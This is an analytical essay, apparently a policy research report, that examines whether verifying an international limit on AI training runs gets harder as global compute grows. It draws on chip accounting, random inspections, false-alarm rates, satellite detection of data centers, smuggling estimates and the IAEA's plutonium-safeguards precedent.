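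| Yearly spending | Amount | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP run | Cost of a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cloud compute, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 1.5% | 15% |
| OpenAI, cloud compute, 2025 | $16.3 billion | 0.6% | 6% |
| OpenAI, compute, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| Average hyperscaler, AI investment, 2026 | $140 billion | 0.07% | 0.7% |

The smaller run would cost an average hyperscaler about what it invests in AI every six hours. Growth has made this cost easier to absorb. In 2024, a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used almost two months of OpenAI's cloud budget, and its finance department would surely have noticed. In 2026, it would use about a week's worth.

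For runs of 10^26 FLOP, further growth makes less difference than one might expect from the falling percentages. A company willing to break the law for a run that uses 0.2 percent of its compute budget would probably also have been willing at 0.6 percent. When the share is this small, fear of exposure deters the company much more than the loss of the work the run displaces.

### The people who would know

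A company with a large fleet can plausibly explain almost any group of busy chips. For example, 16,000 chips could be selecting advertisements, generating video or running another company's chatbot. As the fleet grows, the company has more such explanations to give an outsider who asks.

The explanation also has to convince people inside the company, and the number of people involved depends mostly on the run. People have to prepare the data, write or adapt the training code, replace broken chips and test the model. They know roughly what they are working on, regardless of how many other chips the company owns. The run's 35 million chip-hours also appear in the billing and power records, whatever the size of the fleet.

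Suppose each person who knows about a run has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. Whatever the fleet's size, the chance that at least one person reports the run is about 10 percent if 10 people know, 39 percent if 50 know, and 87 percent if 200 know.

Real accomplices are not independent, and a violator would choose loyal ones. Some may not realize that the run breaks the rules, particularly if each sees only a small part of the work. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. The effectiveness of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie without being caught. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic that both methods will work, partly because they have strong precedents.

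The disagreement may arise from different assumptions about who is watching. An engineer who reports an employer to the government can hope for legal protection and perhaps a reward, but one who reports a secret state project to a foreign power risks prison or worse. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state, but a government that is hiding a run has strong reason to obstruct these protections. Foreign intelligence agencies could recruit sources without that government's permission, though other countries may struggle to verify the agencies' claims.

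Records have a similar weakness. A customer can't rewrite its cloud provider's bills, but a company that owns its chips controls its own logs, and a cooperative government could help it produce a consistent false set. The false records would still have to match the electricity supplier's meter readings and what staff remember, and the more chip-hours the run used, the more the company would have to explain.

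The number of witnesses could also fall for reasons unrelated to fleet size. The run in the example needs 16,000 H100s but only about 6,400 B200s, and fewer chips need fewer technicians. AI agents that write the training code and handle routine failures would reduce the number of witnesses further. A run that needed 200 people might eventually need ten, which in the illustration above would lower the chance of a report from 87 percent to 10 percent.

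## Whether monitoring error grows with the fleet

Premise 3 of the argument from growth is that the smallest training run that monitors can detect grows in step with legitimate compute. At declared sites, this is true if monitors compare totals or inspect a fixed number of chips each year, but false if they check a constant fraction of the computing capacity, or all of it, and each check works.

### Accounting by totals

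Suppose monitors estimate how much computing a fleet did and compare it with what the owner has accounted for. If the estimate can be wrong by a constant fraction e, monitors can miss unreported use of up to e × C, where C is the size of the fleet. For a fleet of 20 million H100-equivalents, the world total sold by the end of 2025, an error of 0.1 percent is 20,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 16,000 needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days.

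Monitors need to be more accurate than this suggests. If they raised an alarm at every discrepancy the size of their usual error, they would often accuse honest companies. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error, a measure of its usual size. If errors follow a bell curve and monitors raise an alarm at discrepancies above 1.645σ, they raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. For them to catch a hidden run 95 percent of the time, the run has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645σ. The detection threshold is therefore 3.29σ, so monitors who want to find a run of 16,000 H100-equivalents need a σ of about 4,900 or less.

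| Fleet | H100-equivalents | Largest σ that still reveals the run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 | 103,000 | 4.7% |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 0.28% |
| World, end of 2025 | 20 million | 0.024% |
| World, end of 2026, extrapolated | 53 million | 0.009% |

The size of the error depends on what monitors count. Baker and colleagues think monitors could count chip-hours in many ways, for example with electricity meters on each server's power supply, protected by cameras and tamper-evident seals. Counting FLOP is harder because monitors have to assume a utilization. If they assume too little, a violator who runs the chips more efficiently can do extra computing that nobody expects it to explain. Assuming too much leaves honest companies unable to account for all the computing they supposedly did. Suppose monitors assume 50 percent, which is common in training, and an honest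 company achieves 40 percent. A fifth of its estimated FLOP then has no explanation. For a fleet like OpenAI's at the end of 2025, that is the computing of about 350,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 20 hidden runs. Baker and colleagues suggest helping companies reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation, which would be unusual work for an arms inspector but probably worthwhile.

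More meters would reduce some of the error. If each server of eight chips had its own meter, OpenAI's fleet would need about 220,000 of them. Independent errors of 1 percent each would cancel almost completely, leaving a total error of about 40 chips. But if monitors also misjudge by 1 percent how much electricity a chip model uses for a given computation, every meter reading leads to the same mistake, and the total is off by 17,400 chips. The independent error grows only as the square root of the fleet's size, while the shared error grows in proportion to it.

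Fine metering also reduces the shared part somewhat. A meter for a whole data center records the electricity used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors as well as AI chips, so monitors must estimate that other use and subtract it. A meter on each AI chip avoids the need for this estimate, but Baker and colleagues note that it may require changes to the server's design, whereas a few standard meters could measure the whole building.

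### The plutonium precedent

The closest precedent is plutonium accounting at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts any of it to weapons. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, within a month. This quantity is the same for a plant of any size, just as a treaty limit in FLOP stays the same as the compute fleet grows.

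Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. *六ヶ所再処理工場の保障措置システム* (Fujimaki 2006), a paper by an employee of the plant's operator, reports that this fuel contains about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A significant quantity (8 kg) is about 0.1 percent of a year's throughput, while measurement errors at such plants were about 1 percent.

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that if inspectors took stock at Rokkasho once a year, they could be confident of a diversion only if at least 246 kilograms were missing, more than 30 significant quantities (cited in Lyman (2005), *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). The calculation uses the same 3.29σ as above, with a σ of 1 percent and a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes.

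For a time, the IAEA's standard effectively included premise 3. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a 1995 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, explains that until the mid-1980s the goal was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms or 3.3 percent of yearly throughput, whichever was larger. For plants that processed up to 30 tonnes of fuel a year, 3.3 percent was no more than 8 kilograms, so the goal stayed at 8 kilograms. At Rokkasho, the goal would have been about 260 kilograms. The IAEA had dropped this standard by 1991. Lyman suggests that dropping it could be seen as a way to conceal how poorly the accounting worked.

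Better instruments did not quickly reduce the percentage error in nuclear monitoring. The IAEA expected an error of 1 percent at a reprocessing plant in 1990 and still expected 1 percent in 2001. AI monitors may improve faster, but if compute keeps growing at its recent rate, they would have to cut their percentage error 2.6-fold every year to keep the absolute error from growing.

More frequent stocktaking would help at a plutonium plant, because less material passes through between counts. Miller found that weekly counts could reveal a sudden loss of 8 kilograms. About 144 kilograms would pass through Rokkasho in a week, and 3.29 percent of that is less than 5 kilograms. But a full count of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly counts would leave no time to process fuel. Operators can instead estimate the plutonium in their tanks and pipes while the plant is running, a method called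 near-real-time accountancy, but these estimates also have errors.

For AI, shorter accounting periods would mostly help against short runs. A 10^26 FLOP run completed in one week needs about 206,000 H100-equivalents, which would stand out in a weekly count. Spread over 90 days, the same run uses about 16,000 every week, so its share of the fleet is no larger in a weekly count than in a monthly one.

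Unexplained discrepancies can also last for years. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994, according to Lyman. Much of it was powder stuck in the equipment, which inspectors could measure only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so they couldn't rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million to clean out and replace equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the gap to less than 10 kilograms. At the British Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Nobody was trying to hide the leak, but the plant's accountants took eight months to notice an anomaly.

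### Watching the routes instead

The IAEA responded by relying less on the totals. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, write that those responsible for monitoring Rokkasho always knew their measurements could not reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity, so they added ways to check that the plant was operating as its owner had declared. More than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems track the fuel and plutonium through the plant, and inspectors analyze samples in a laboratory on site. Fujimaki gives the same reason for the extra systems and compares them to the layers of protection in a nuclear power station.

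This approach works because stolen plutonium has to leave the plant by a physical route. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that a gap in the accounts is rarely conclusive, so inspectors also study the plant's design to make sure every route is monitored. The number of routes probably depends much more on the plant's layout than on how much plutonium passes through it, and a camera at a doorway doesn't become less accurate when the plant doubles its output.

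But it was expensive. Some of the measures cost more than the international experts who recommended them had expected, according to Ehinger and Johnson, and inspectors need a lot of time to review the camera footage. Many of the instruments originally had little protection against false data, and adding that protection later raised their cost considerably. Inspectors also couldn't verify every relevant feature of the design, so they fully checked the most important ones and randomly sampled the rest.

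Lyman was not convinced that it worked. None of the reports on Rokkasho that he had seen by 2005 claimed that inspectors could meet the 8-kilogram goal there. He also noted that the system's designers attributed its success to open cooperation by Japan and the operator, which a state with something to hide would not offer. The precedent therefore supports premise 3 quite strongly for totals, but it is weaker evidence that watching routes can solve the problem, since no one knows how many diversions such a system would miss.

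Chips have a major advantage over dissolved plutonium because inspectors can count them. Inspectors can also count the fuel at a reprocessing plant until the plant cuts it up, mostly by using cameras and seals to track whole fuel assemblies. A chip stays in one piece and has a serial number, so inspectors can select particular chips and examine them.

### Inspecting chips at random

Suppose that k chips in a fleet of N took part in a forbidden run, and that inspectors can recognize any such chip when they examine it. Each randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − k/N of being innocent. If the inspectors examine n chips, the probability that they find at least one from the run is:

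1 − (1 − k/N)^n

The table shows how many inspections give a 95 percent chance of finding a run that used 16,000 chips, assuming every chip is an H100.

| Chips in the fleet | Inspections needed | Fraction of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 186 | 0.019% |
| 1.74 million | 325 | 0.019% |
| 10 million | 1,871 | 0.019% |
| 53 million | 9,922 | 0.019% |

The number of inspections needed for a given chance of detection grows with the fleet, but the fraction of chips inspected hardly changes. If inspectors still examined only 186 chips when the fleet grew from 1 million to 10 million, their chance of finding the run would fall from 95 to 26 percent. The smallest run they could find with 95 percent probability would grow tenfold, to 160,000 chips. So premise 3 holds for random inspections if the number of inspections is fixed, but not if it grows with the fleet.

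If the owner replaced 10 million H100s with 4 million chips that are 2.5 times as fast, the run would need 6,400 of them. Inspectors would still have to examine 1,871 chips, which is now 0.047 percent of the fleet. The number of inspections depends on the fleet's total speed divided by the size of the run, whether the fleet grows through more chips or better ones. If the treaty limit also fell to a third of its previous level each year as the fleet grew, which might be necessary if training methods keep improving, inspectors would need 7.8 times as many inspections each year as the year before.

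The formula also assumes that an inspection always reveals whether a chip took part. If inspectors recognized only half of the chips from the run, they would have to examine about twice as many, and that factor would stay the same as the fleet grew. If a violator could erase every trace, no number of inspections would reveal the run. A chip looks the same after training a forbidden model as after answering customers' questions, so inspectors need it to keep a record of its work.

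In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes such a record. A model being trained is too large for one chip, so each chip holds some of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. At random times, software built into the chip would copy these weights to storage and compute a hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce. Inspectors would get the hash. The owner would have to keep the copied weights and a training transcript, which includes the data and settings that produced the model.

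When inspectors examine a chip, they first check its serial number to confirm it is the one they requested. They then read its hashes and look for signs that someone has tampered with the recording. The owner must match each hash to a transcript, and the inspectors test whether the training it describes would have produced the hashed weights. If the transcript is genuine, it shows how large the run was. The design is meant to do this without disclosing the model or its data to the inspectors, although parts of the method for checking transcripts were still unsolved in 2023.

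Shavit's sampling formula is the one above with two additions. The first accounts for the chance that a chip recorded nothing while it was part of the run. A chip that makes one record every ten days on average has a 95 percent chance of making at least one in 30 days. The second accounts for repeated rounds of inspection during a long run. Using fewer chips for longer increases a violator's chance of escape by less than 5 percent, because inspectors have more opportunities to find each chip.

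For a 90 percent chance of catching each run within 30 days of its end, Shavit calculates these numbers of inspections a year:

| Size of run (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

Finding the smallest run in the table would require inspecting about a quarter of the chips every year, compared with 0.06 percent for the largest. Random inspection is practical for large runs but quickly becomes impractical as runs get smaller.

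Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system. Finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit chose this number of chips to represent the world after several more years of growth. They are equivalent to about 30 million H100s, a total the world's stock had already passed by the autumn of 2026. For 350 million H100-equivalents, the extrapolated stock at the end of 2028, the same calculation gives 2.7 million inspections a year and 2,700 inspectors, or about 270 inspectors if the run is 10^26 FLOP.

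The guarantee is weaker than it appears in the table. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a record from the first 10^26 FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped there. The calculation therefore applies only to runs of at least twice the limit. Monitors can compensate by aiming at runs half as large, which doubles the number of inspections. They would also usually find the run after it had finished. To catch it earlier, they would have to look for training that had used only a fraction of the limit and inspect chips continuously.

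Several owners could also combine small parts of their fleets in one run, and inspectors who audited only one owner would have a poor chance of finding it. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling the world's chips together, which is why the international figures are so much larger.

Exempt chips are a more serious problem. AI chips can also model the climate, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell such work from training. Schools and small laboratories might need exemptions too. If 1 percent of a fleet of 1.74 million chips were exempt, those chips could do the whole run. Premise 3 would then apply again, because the exempt part would grow with the fleet even if inspections of the rest worked perfectly. Exempting a fixed number of chips for each owner would avoid this, though it would restrict a growing university.

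### Following up suspicious computations

Monitors can also examine data on each computation, such as its power use, and investigate the computations that look suspicious. If the false alarm rate is constant, the number of false alarms grows with the number of legitimate computations.

The size of the stock limits how many legitimate computations can be as large as the forbidden run. A stock of 20 million H100-equivalents can run at most 1,250 computations at once if each uses 16,000, or about 5,000 a year if each lasts 90 days. The table assumes that the entire stock is used for such computations, so it overstates the problem at this size.

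| End of year | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Computations of this size a year, at most | False alarms at a rate of 1% | Rate that would keep false alarms at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 2026, extrapolated | 53 million | 13,000 | 130 | 0.4% |
| 2028, extrapolated | 350 million | 89,000 | 890 | 0.06% |

The power-meter simulations by Kimpson and colleagues had a false alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, if a single forbidden run had taken place in 2025, any given alarm would have had about a 1 in 50 chance of being the one caused by that run. With the 2028 stock of compute, the chance would be about 1 in 900. Some of the other alarms could come from correctly identified training that the agreement allows, since a power meter can't show whether the owner has permission.

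Monitors can lower the false alarm rate without losing much sensitivity, however. Suppose the test gives each computation a score, and the scores of legitimate computations follow a bell curve. Monitors can lower the rate from 1 percent to 0.06 percent by raising the alarm level from 2.3 to about 3.25 standard deviations. The signal from a forbidden run would then have to average 4.9 standard deviations, instead of 4.0, to have a 95 percent chance of detection. The smallest detectable signal has grown by less than a quarter while the stock has grown more than 17-fold, which is very different from premise 3.

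A second test would help even more if its errors were independent of the first test's. If each had a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a legitimate computation would fail both only once in 10,000 times. That hundredfold drop in false alarms would offset almost five years of growth at 2.6-fold a year. If each test caught 96 percent of forbidden runs, 92 percent would still fail both.

The two tests' errors are unlikely to be independent for real computations. A legitimate job with unusual power use may also have unusual network traffic, so the second test would remove fewer false alarms than multiplying the error rates implies. New kinds of AI work also appear every year, and nobody can calibrate a test on computations that don't exist yet. Such look-alikes, like the mine blasts that seismologists can mistake for nuclear tests, need to be explained individually or by type of work.

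Monitors can check a declared computation by repeating it and comparing the results, but this can cause false alarms because chips round off numbers, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Baker and colleagues think companies could fix this and similar problems fairly easily, at least when a finished model is answering users. Memory faults would remain. Studies have found rates of up to 1 or up to 30 faults per billion device-hours. If each of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were one chip, the fleet would run for about 15 billion chip-hours a year and might produce 15 to 460 such faults. Faults would become more common as the fleet grew, but monitors could simply run the affected computations again.

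The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what monitors do after each one. Baker and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with a request for clarification and continues with a closer investigation, such as more random inspections at the suspicious site. In extreme cases, monitors could demand that the owner turn off its chips while they investigate. At the late-November H100 rental price of $2.95 an hour, shutting down a data center the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $85 million a day. A monitoring system could therefore tolerate hundreds of requests for clarification a year but very few mistaken shutdowns.

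Nuclear inspectors had long worked with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. At a plant that takes stock once a year, this means one false alarm every 20 years. Checking 5,000 computations a year at the same rate would produce 250 false alarms annually. Lyman argued that the IAEA should accept more false alarms to miss fewer diversions, just as people accept stricter airport security. The analogy seems weak for accusations between rival states. Even when the IAEA had few unresolved discrepancies, it was reluctant to treat them as violations, according to Lyman's own evidence.

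### Checking every chip or site

Monitors could avoid both the sampling problem and the shared error in totals by checking what every chip does, and Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this. Security features inside each chip could record its activity, a method that might eventually have the smallest margin of error. Separate devices could copy the data that chips send one another and check whether it fits the owner's declared computation. Other devices could measure power use, and a small computing cluster that both sides trust could repeat parts of the declared work.

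If a check works for one chip, it should work equally well in a fleet of a thousand chips or ten million. Hiding a run of 16,000 chips would then require defeating 16,000 checks, however large the rest of the fleet was, and premise 3 would be false.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a check that works without identifying the computation. Chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data, while those that answer users' questions send out only text. Monitors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and make the connections between groups very slow. A run on 16,000 chips would span 125 groups, and the slow links between them should make it impractical. The check would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to visit the site, but they wouldn't need to see any code. A violator might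 still find training methods that exchange less data, so the permitted speed might have to fall over time.

These systems were mostly unfinished when their proponents described them. The same report, from November 2024, judged that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the other methods needed years of research. One exception was a secure processor attached to each chip, which engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then add to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that someone still had to design or find suitable devices for copying data between chips. They expected that violators could get around most of the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues were more optimistic, with their estimate of a few years.

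A violator may also attack the devices. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security, so inspectors would need to look for damage afterward. A design flaw would be much worse than a damaged device, because every chip of that model would have it. The whole fleet would then share the error, as with the misjudged electricity use earlier, and checking more chips would not help. This is a strong reason to combine methods that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

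Monitoring devices sometimes fail without any tampering. If one in a thousand were out of order at any time, 20,000 chips in a fleet of 20 million would be unmonitored, more than the run needs. This resembles premise 3, except that inspectors would know which devices had failed. Random failures would also be scattered across many buildings, whereas a training run works best on chips with fast connections to one another. A cluster of 16,000 chips whose monitoring devices had all failed would attract attention. Inspectors do need a rule that chips stop working, or are inspected soon, when their monitoring devices fail.

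### Whether the cost per chip stays constant

Much of the monitoring equipment should cost about the same per chip, whatever the size of the fleet. A $2,000 monitoring device for a server with eight H100s at $28,000 each would add about 0.9 percent to the price of the chips, and mass production might make the device cheaper. Storing the records is cheaper still. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data a model processes for users would add on the order of 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing it.

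Research and design cost the same for a small fleet as for a large one, so their cost per chip falls as the fleet grows. But monitors would have to repeat some of this work for each new chip model, examining its security features and measuring how much power it uses for different computations. The total cost of these repeats depends on how often chipmakers release new models, and the work could cause delays even if its cost is small compared with the industry's revenue.

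Human labor is harder to scale. The 2,700 inspectors in the extrapolation from Shavit's figures would cost $1.35 billion a year if each cost $500,000, including travel and equipment. That is about 0.1 percent of expected world spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026. An agency that needed 2.6 times as many inspectors every year would probably have more trouble training them than paying for them. Automation could help with routine work, though Ehinger and Johnson still considered the observations of well-trained inspectors inside the plant the most valuable resource at Rokkasho.

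Public agencies also rarely get budgets that more than double every year. A fee on each unit of computing capacity sold would make the budget grow with the fleet. The owners would pay most of the cost, as Ehinger and Johnson recommend for nuclear plants, and would hardly notice it at these prices.

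## Undeclared sites and what can be seen from outside

The checks at declared sites work only if monitors know where the chips are. An undeclared data center has no inspectors or meters, so monitors have to find the building before they can ask what it computes. Lawful data centers elsewhere don't hide the building's heat. But newer chips let a violator do more computing with the same electricity, and a larger chip market may make it easier to get those chips unnoticed.

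### How small a site outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities that use at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, they think monitors could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

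Cooling equipment makes a data center harder to hide. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which the equipment must remove from the building. A facility for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space but also cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers therefore looks unusual from above.

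Smaller sites lack this feature. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. The table also lists the largest run each site could complete in about five months at 40 percent utilization.

| Power | H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment | Largest run in five months (FLOP) |
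|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megawatts | 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 10^24 |
| 1 megawatt | 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital | 10^25 |
| 10 megawatts | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 10^26 |
| 100 megawatts | 100,000 | Much more of the same equipment | 10^27 |

The value of outside detection depends heavily on the treaty limit. A violator could break the 10^24 FLOP ban in MIRI's draft treaty with one container of chips, but would need either a very large site or several years to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

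Even a 10-megawatt site can have little cooling equipment visible from outside. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each on one building at Google's data center in Omaha, and estimated that together they could remove about 210 megawatts of heat, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit document. That is about 15 megawatts per fan, so one fan of that size, 5.5 meters across, could be enough for a 10-megawatt site.

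Electricity records have similar limits. A utility would notice a customer that draws 10 megawatts day and night, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories do this too. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Monitors would need the utility's cooperation to see the records, and a site that generates its own power would not appear in them.

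Monitors could also listen for the vibrations of cooling fans and compressors, much as test-ban monitors listen for nuclear explosions. This might help with underground sites, where satellite images show little. But the sensors have to be near the suspected building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

More lawful data centers mean more sites that look like an undeclared one from outside. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the number has surely risen since. However, if a treaty required owners to declare their sites, analysts could rule out the declared ones. Any undeclared AI data center they then found would violate the treaty simply by being undeclared, so they would not have to prove what it was computing.

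### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

The figure of 10 megawatts rests mainly on a small experiment by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and none of the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

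Four misses are not much evidence, because a program that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The largest of the missed sites was only 3.2 megawatts, so the results fit a detection limit of 4 megawatts as well as one of 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

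The figure may also be too optimistic, because recognizing a data center in a given image is easier than finding one somewhere in a country. If a country has five million commercial buildings and the program wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, analysts would have to examine 5,000 false alarms, which is feasible but slow. At 1 percent, they would have to examine 50,000.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, gives a less optimistic assessment of searching for unknown sites. It warns that analysts may be unable to identify even data centers of 50 to 100 megawatts without already knowing their locations, because the buildings can look too generic. It describes satellite images as more useful for following construction at a known site.

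A data center may have no obvious cooling equipment outside even when its owner isn't trying to hide it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external cooling fans, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Analysts can still look for backup generators and electrical substations. Epoch AI also expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, so newer chips may make sites easier to identify by their cooling.

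Better searches are possible but expensive. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million at the lowest price and $1.9 billion at $200 per square kilometer. A large government could pay that, and several governments have their own satellites. Thermal cameras may also help. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish warm features about 3.5 meters across, which would probably be enough to show heat from a large data center.

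Monitors may also detect an undeclared data center while it is being built. A data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, and satellites can record the cleared land, foundations and steel frame. If an informant later names a location, analysts can check old images of it, much as seismologists found 26 additional Soviet tests in old recordings. Looking for construction works less well if the violator moves chips into an existing building.

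### More compute from the same power

A 10-megawatt site gives off about the same heat whether its chips are old or new, but newer chips do more computing with that power. Epoch AI reports that the record for compute at a single data center has grown 3.3-fold a year and the record for power 2.3-fold, which implies that compute per watt grows about 1.43-fold a year.

Koopmanschap and Barten assume one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. On that assumption, a 10-megawatt site needs 146 days to perform 10^26 FLOP today. If compute per watt keeps growing 1.43-fold a year, then in two years a 10-megawatt site with the latest chips would need about 72 days.

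Real sites vary considerably in compute per watt. The table applies the values for several data centers to a hypothetical 10-megawatt site, again at 40 percent utilization. The figures for the first two sites come from Epoch AI, and those for Google's site come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

| Same compute per watt as | H100-equivalents in 10 megawatts | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 11,800 | 124 |
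| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 7,900 | 185 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | 4,800 | 307 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 8,400 | 174 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late summer 2028 | 22,900 | 64 |

The projection for Omaha implies that compute there grows about 1.65-fold a year, somewhat faster than the trend in record sites. A violator limited to Huawei's less efficient chips would need about two and a half times as long as one with chips like those at Colossus 2, so export controls make detection easier.

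Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes 16,000 H100-equivalents, which need 16 megawatts at one kilowatt each. If compute per watt grows 1.43-fold a year, the power needed would fall below 10 megawatts in about 16 months, around April 2028. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP already needs just 1.6 megawatts. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs 160 megawatts, and it would take almost eight years for that requirement to fall below 10.

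So the detection threshold at undeclared sites, measured in FLOP, rises, as premise 3 of the argument from growth requires. But it rises about 1.43-fold a year, much more slowly than the world's stock of compute, which has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. The threshold would rise just as fast if the world only replaced old chips with new ones, without adding more.

The estimate that compute per watt grows 1.43-fold a year is quite uncertain. Epoch AI fitted the compute trend to only ten observations, several of them from the same sites, and simulations of the errors in the data gave growth rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. With power growing 2.3-fold a year, compute per watt could be flat or growing as much as 2.2-fold a year. After two years of growth in that range, the 10-megawatt site would need between 30 and 146 days for the training run.

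The power and compute records also sometimes belong to different sites. New Carlisle currently has the most power and Colossus 2 the most compute. Epoch AI usually calculates a site's compute from its power and the chips its owner was probably buying, so the trend partly reflects assumptions about chips. Epoch AI expects no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so the record may be a poor measure of chip progress until then.

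The power figures in the table cover only computing equipment. Cooling and other needs add 20 to 50 percent, so if the 10-megawatt limit applies to the whole facility, each run would take 20 to 50 percent longer.

To make a secret site faster, its owner also has to bring in new chips, and every delivery gives monitors another chance to notice. If states managed to track all new chips, better compute per watt elsewhere would not help the owner.

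### Chips without a known owner

A violator also needs chips that monitors cannot trace. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a total of 20.2 million chips, probably measured in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI gives the same total in that unit. Researchers had not linked 4.5 million of these to a named company. They attributed 1.12 million of the unlinked chips to China as a group and 3.36 million to various other owners.

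Most of these owners are probably not hiding their chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the "other" owners include smaller cloud companies, national research laboratories, and businesses that buy their own chips. The largest of the smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity. If CoreWeave uses 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, as OpenAI's data centers do, that capacity would support about 770,000 H100-equivalents, almost a quarter of the 3.36 million. The Chinese category covers purchases through official channels, so those chips are not secret either.

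Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and they use that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is far too loose to reassure a monitor, because a cluster that size could carry out about 60 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time.

Whether the untraced pool grows depends on how much tracing improves. A pool of a million was about 5 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. At the same percentage, it would reach about 2.6 million by the end of 2026, using the extrapolated stock of 53 million. To keep it at a million, researchers would have to cut the untraced share to less than 2 percent. Hyperscalers own a growing share of chips, which makes this easier, but the amount outside their fleets has been growing too.

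Further growth in the global stock of AI chips may not matter much for detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP, because the stock is already much larger than the run needs. To rule out such a run by tracing chips alone, monitors would have had to account for 99.92 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, and would have to account for 99.97 percent at the end of 2026. Both targets are extremely demanding, and today's public data fall far short of them.

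### Evidence from smuggling

Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can disappear from view, at least for a while. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 159,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024, roughly 3 percent of worldwide sales, and 480,000 in 2025, roughly 4 percent. Smuggling therefore grew about as fast as the market, though the 90 percent interval for 2025 is wide, from 189,000 to 1.3 million. Stricter American export rules explain part of the increase in smuggling.

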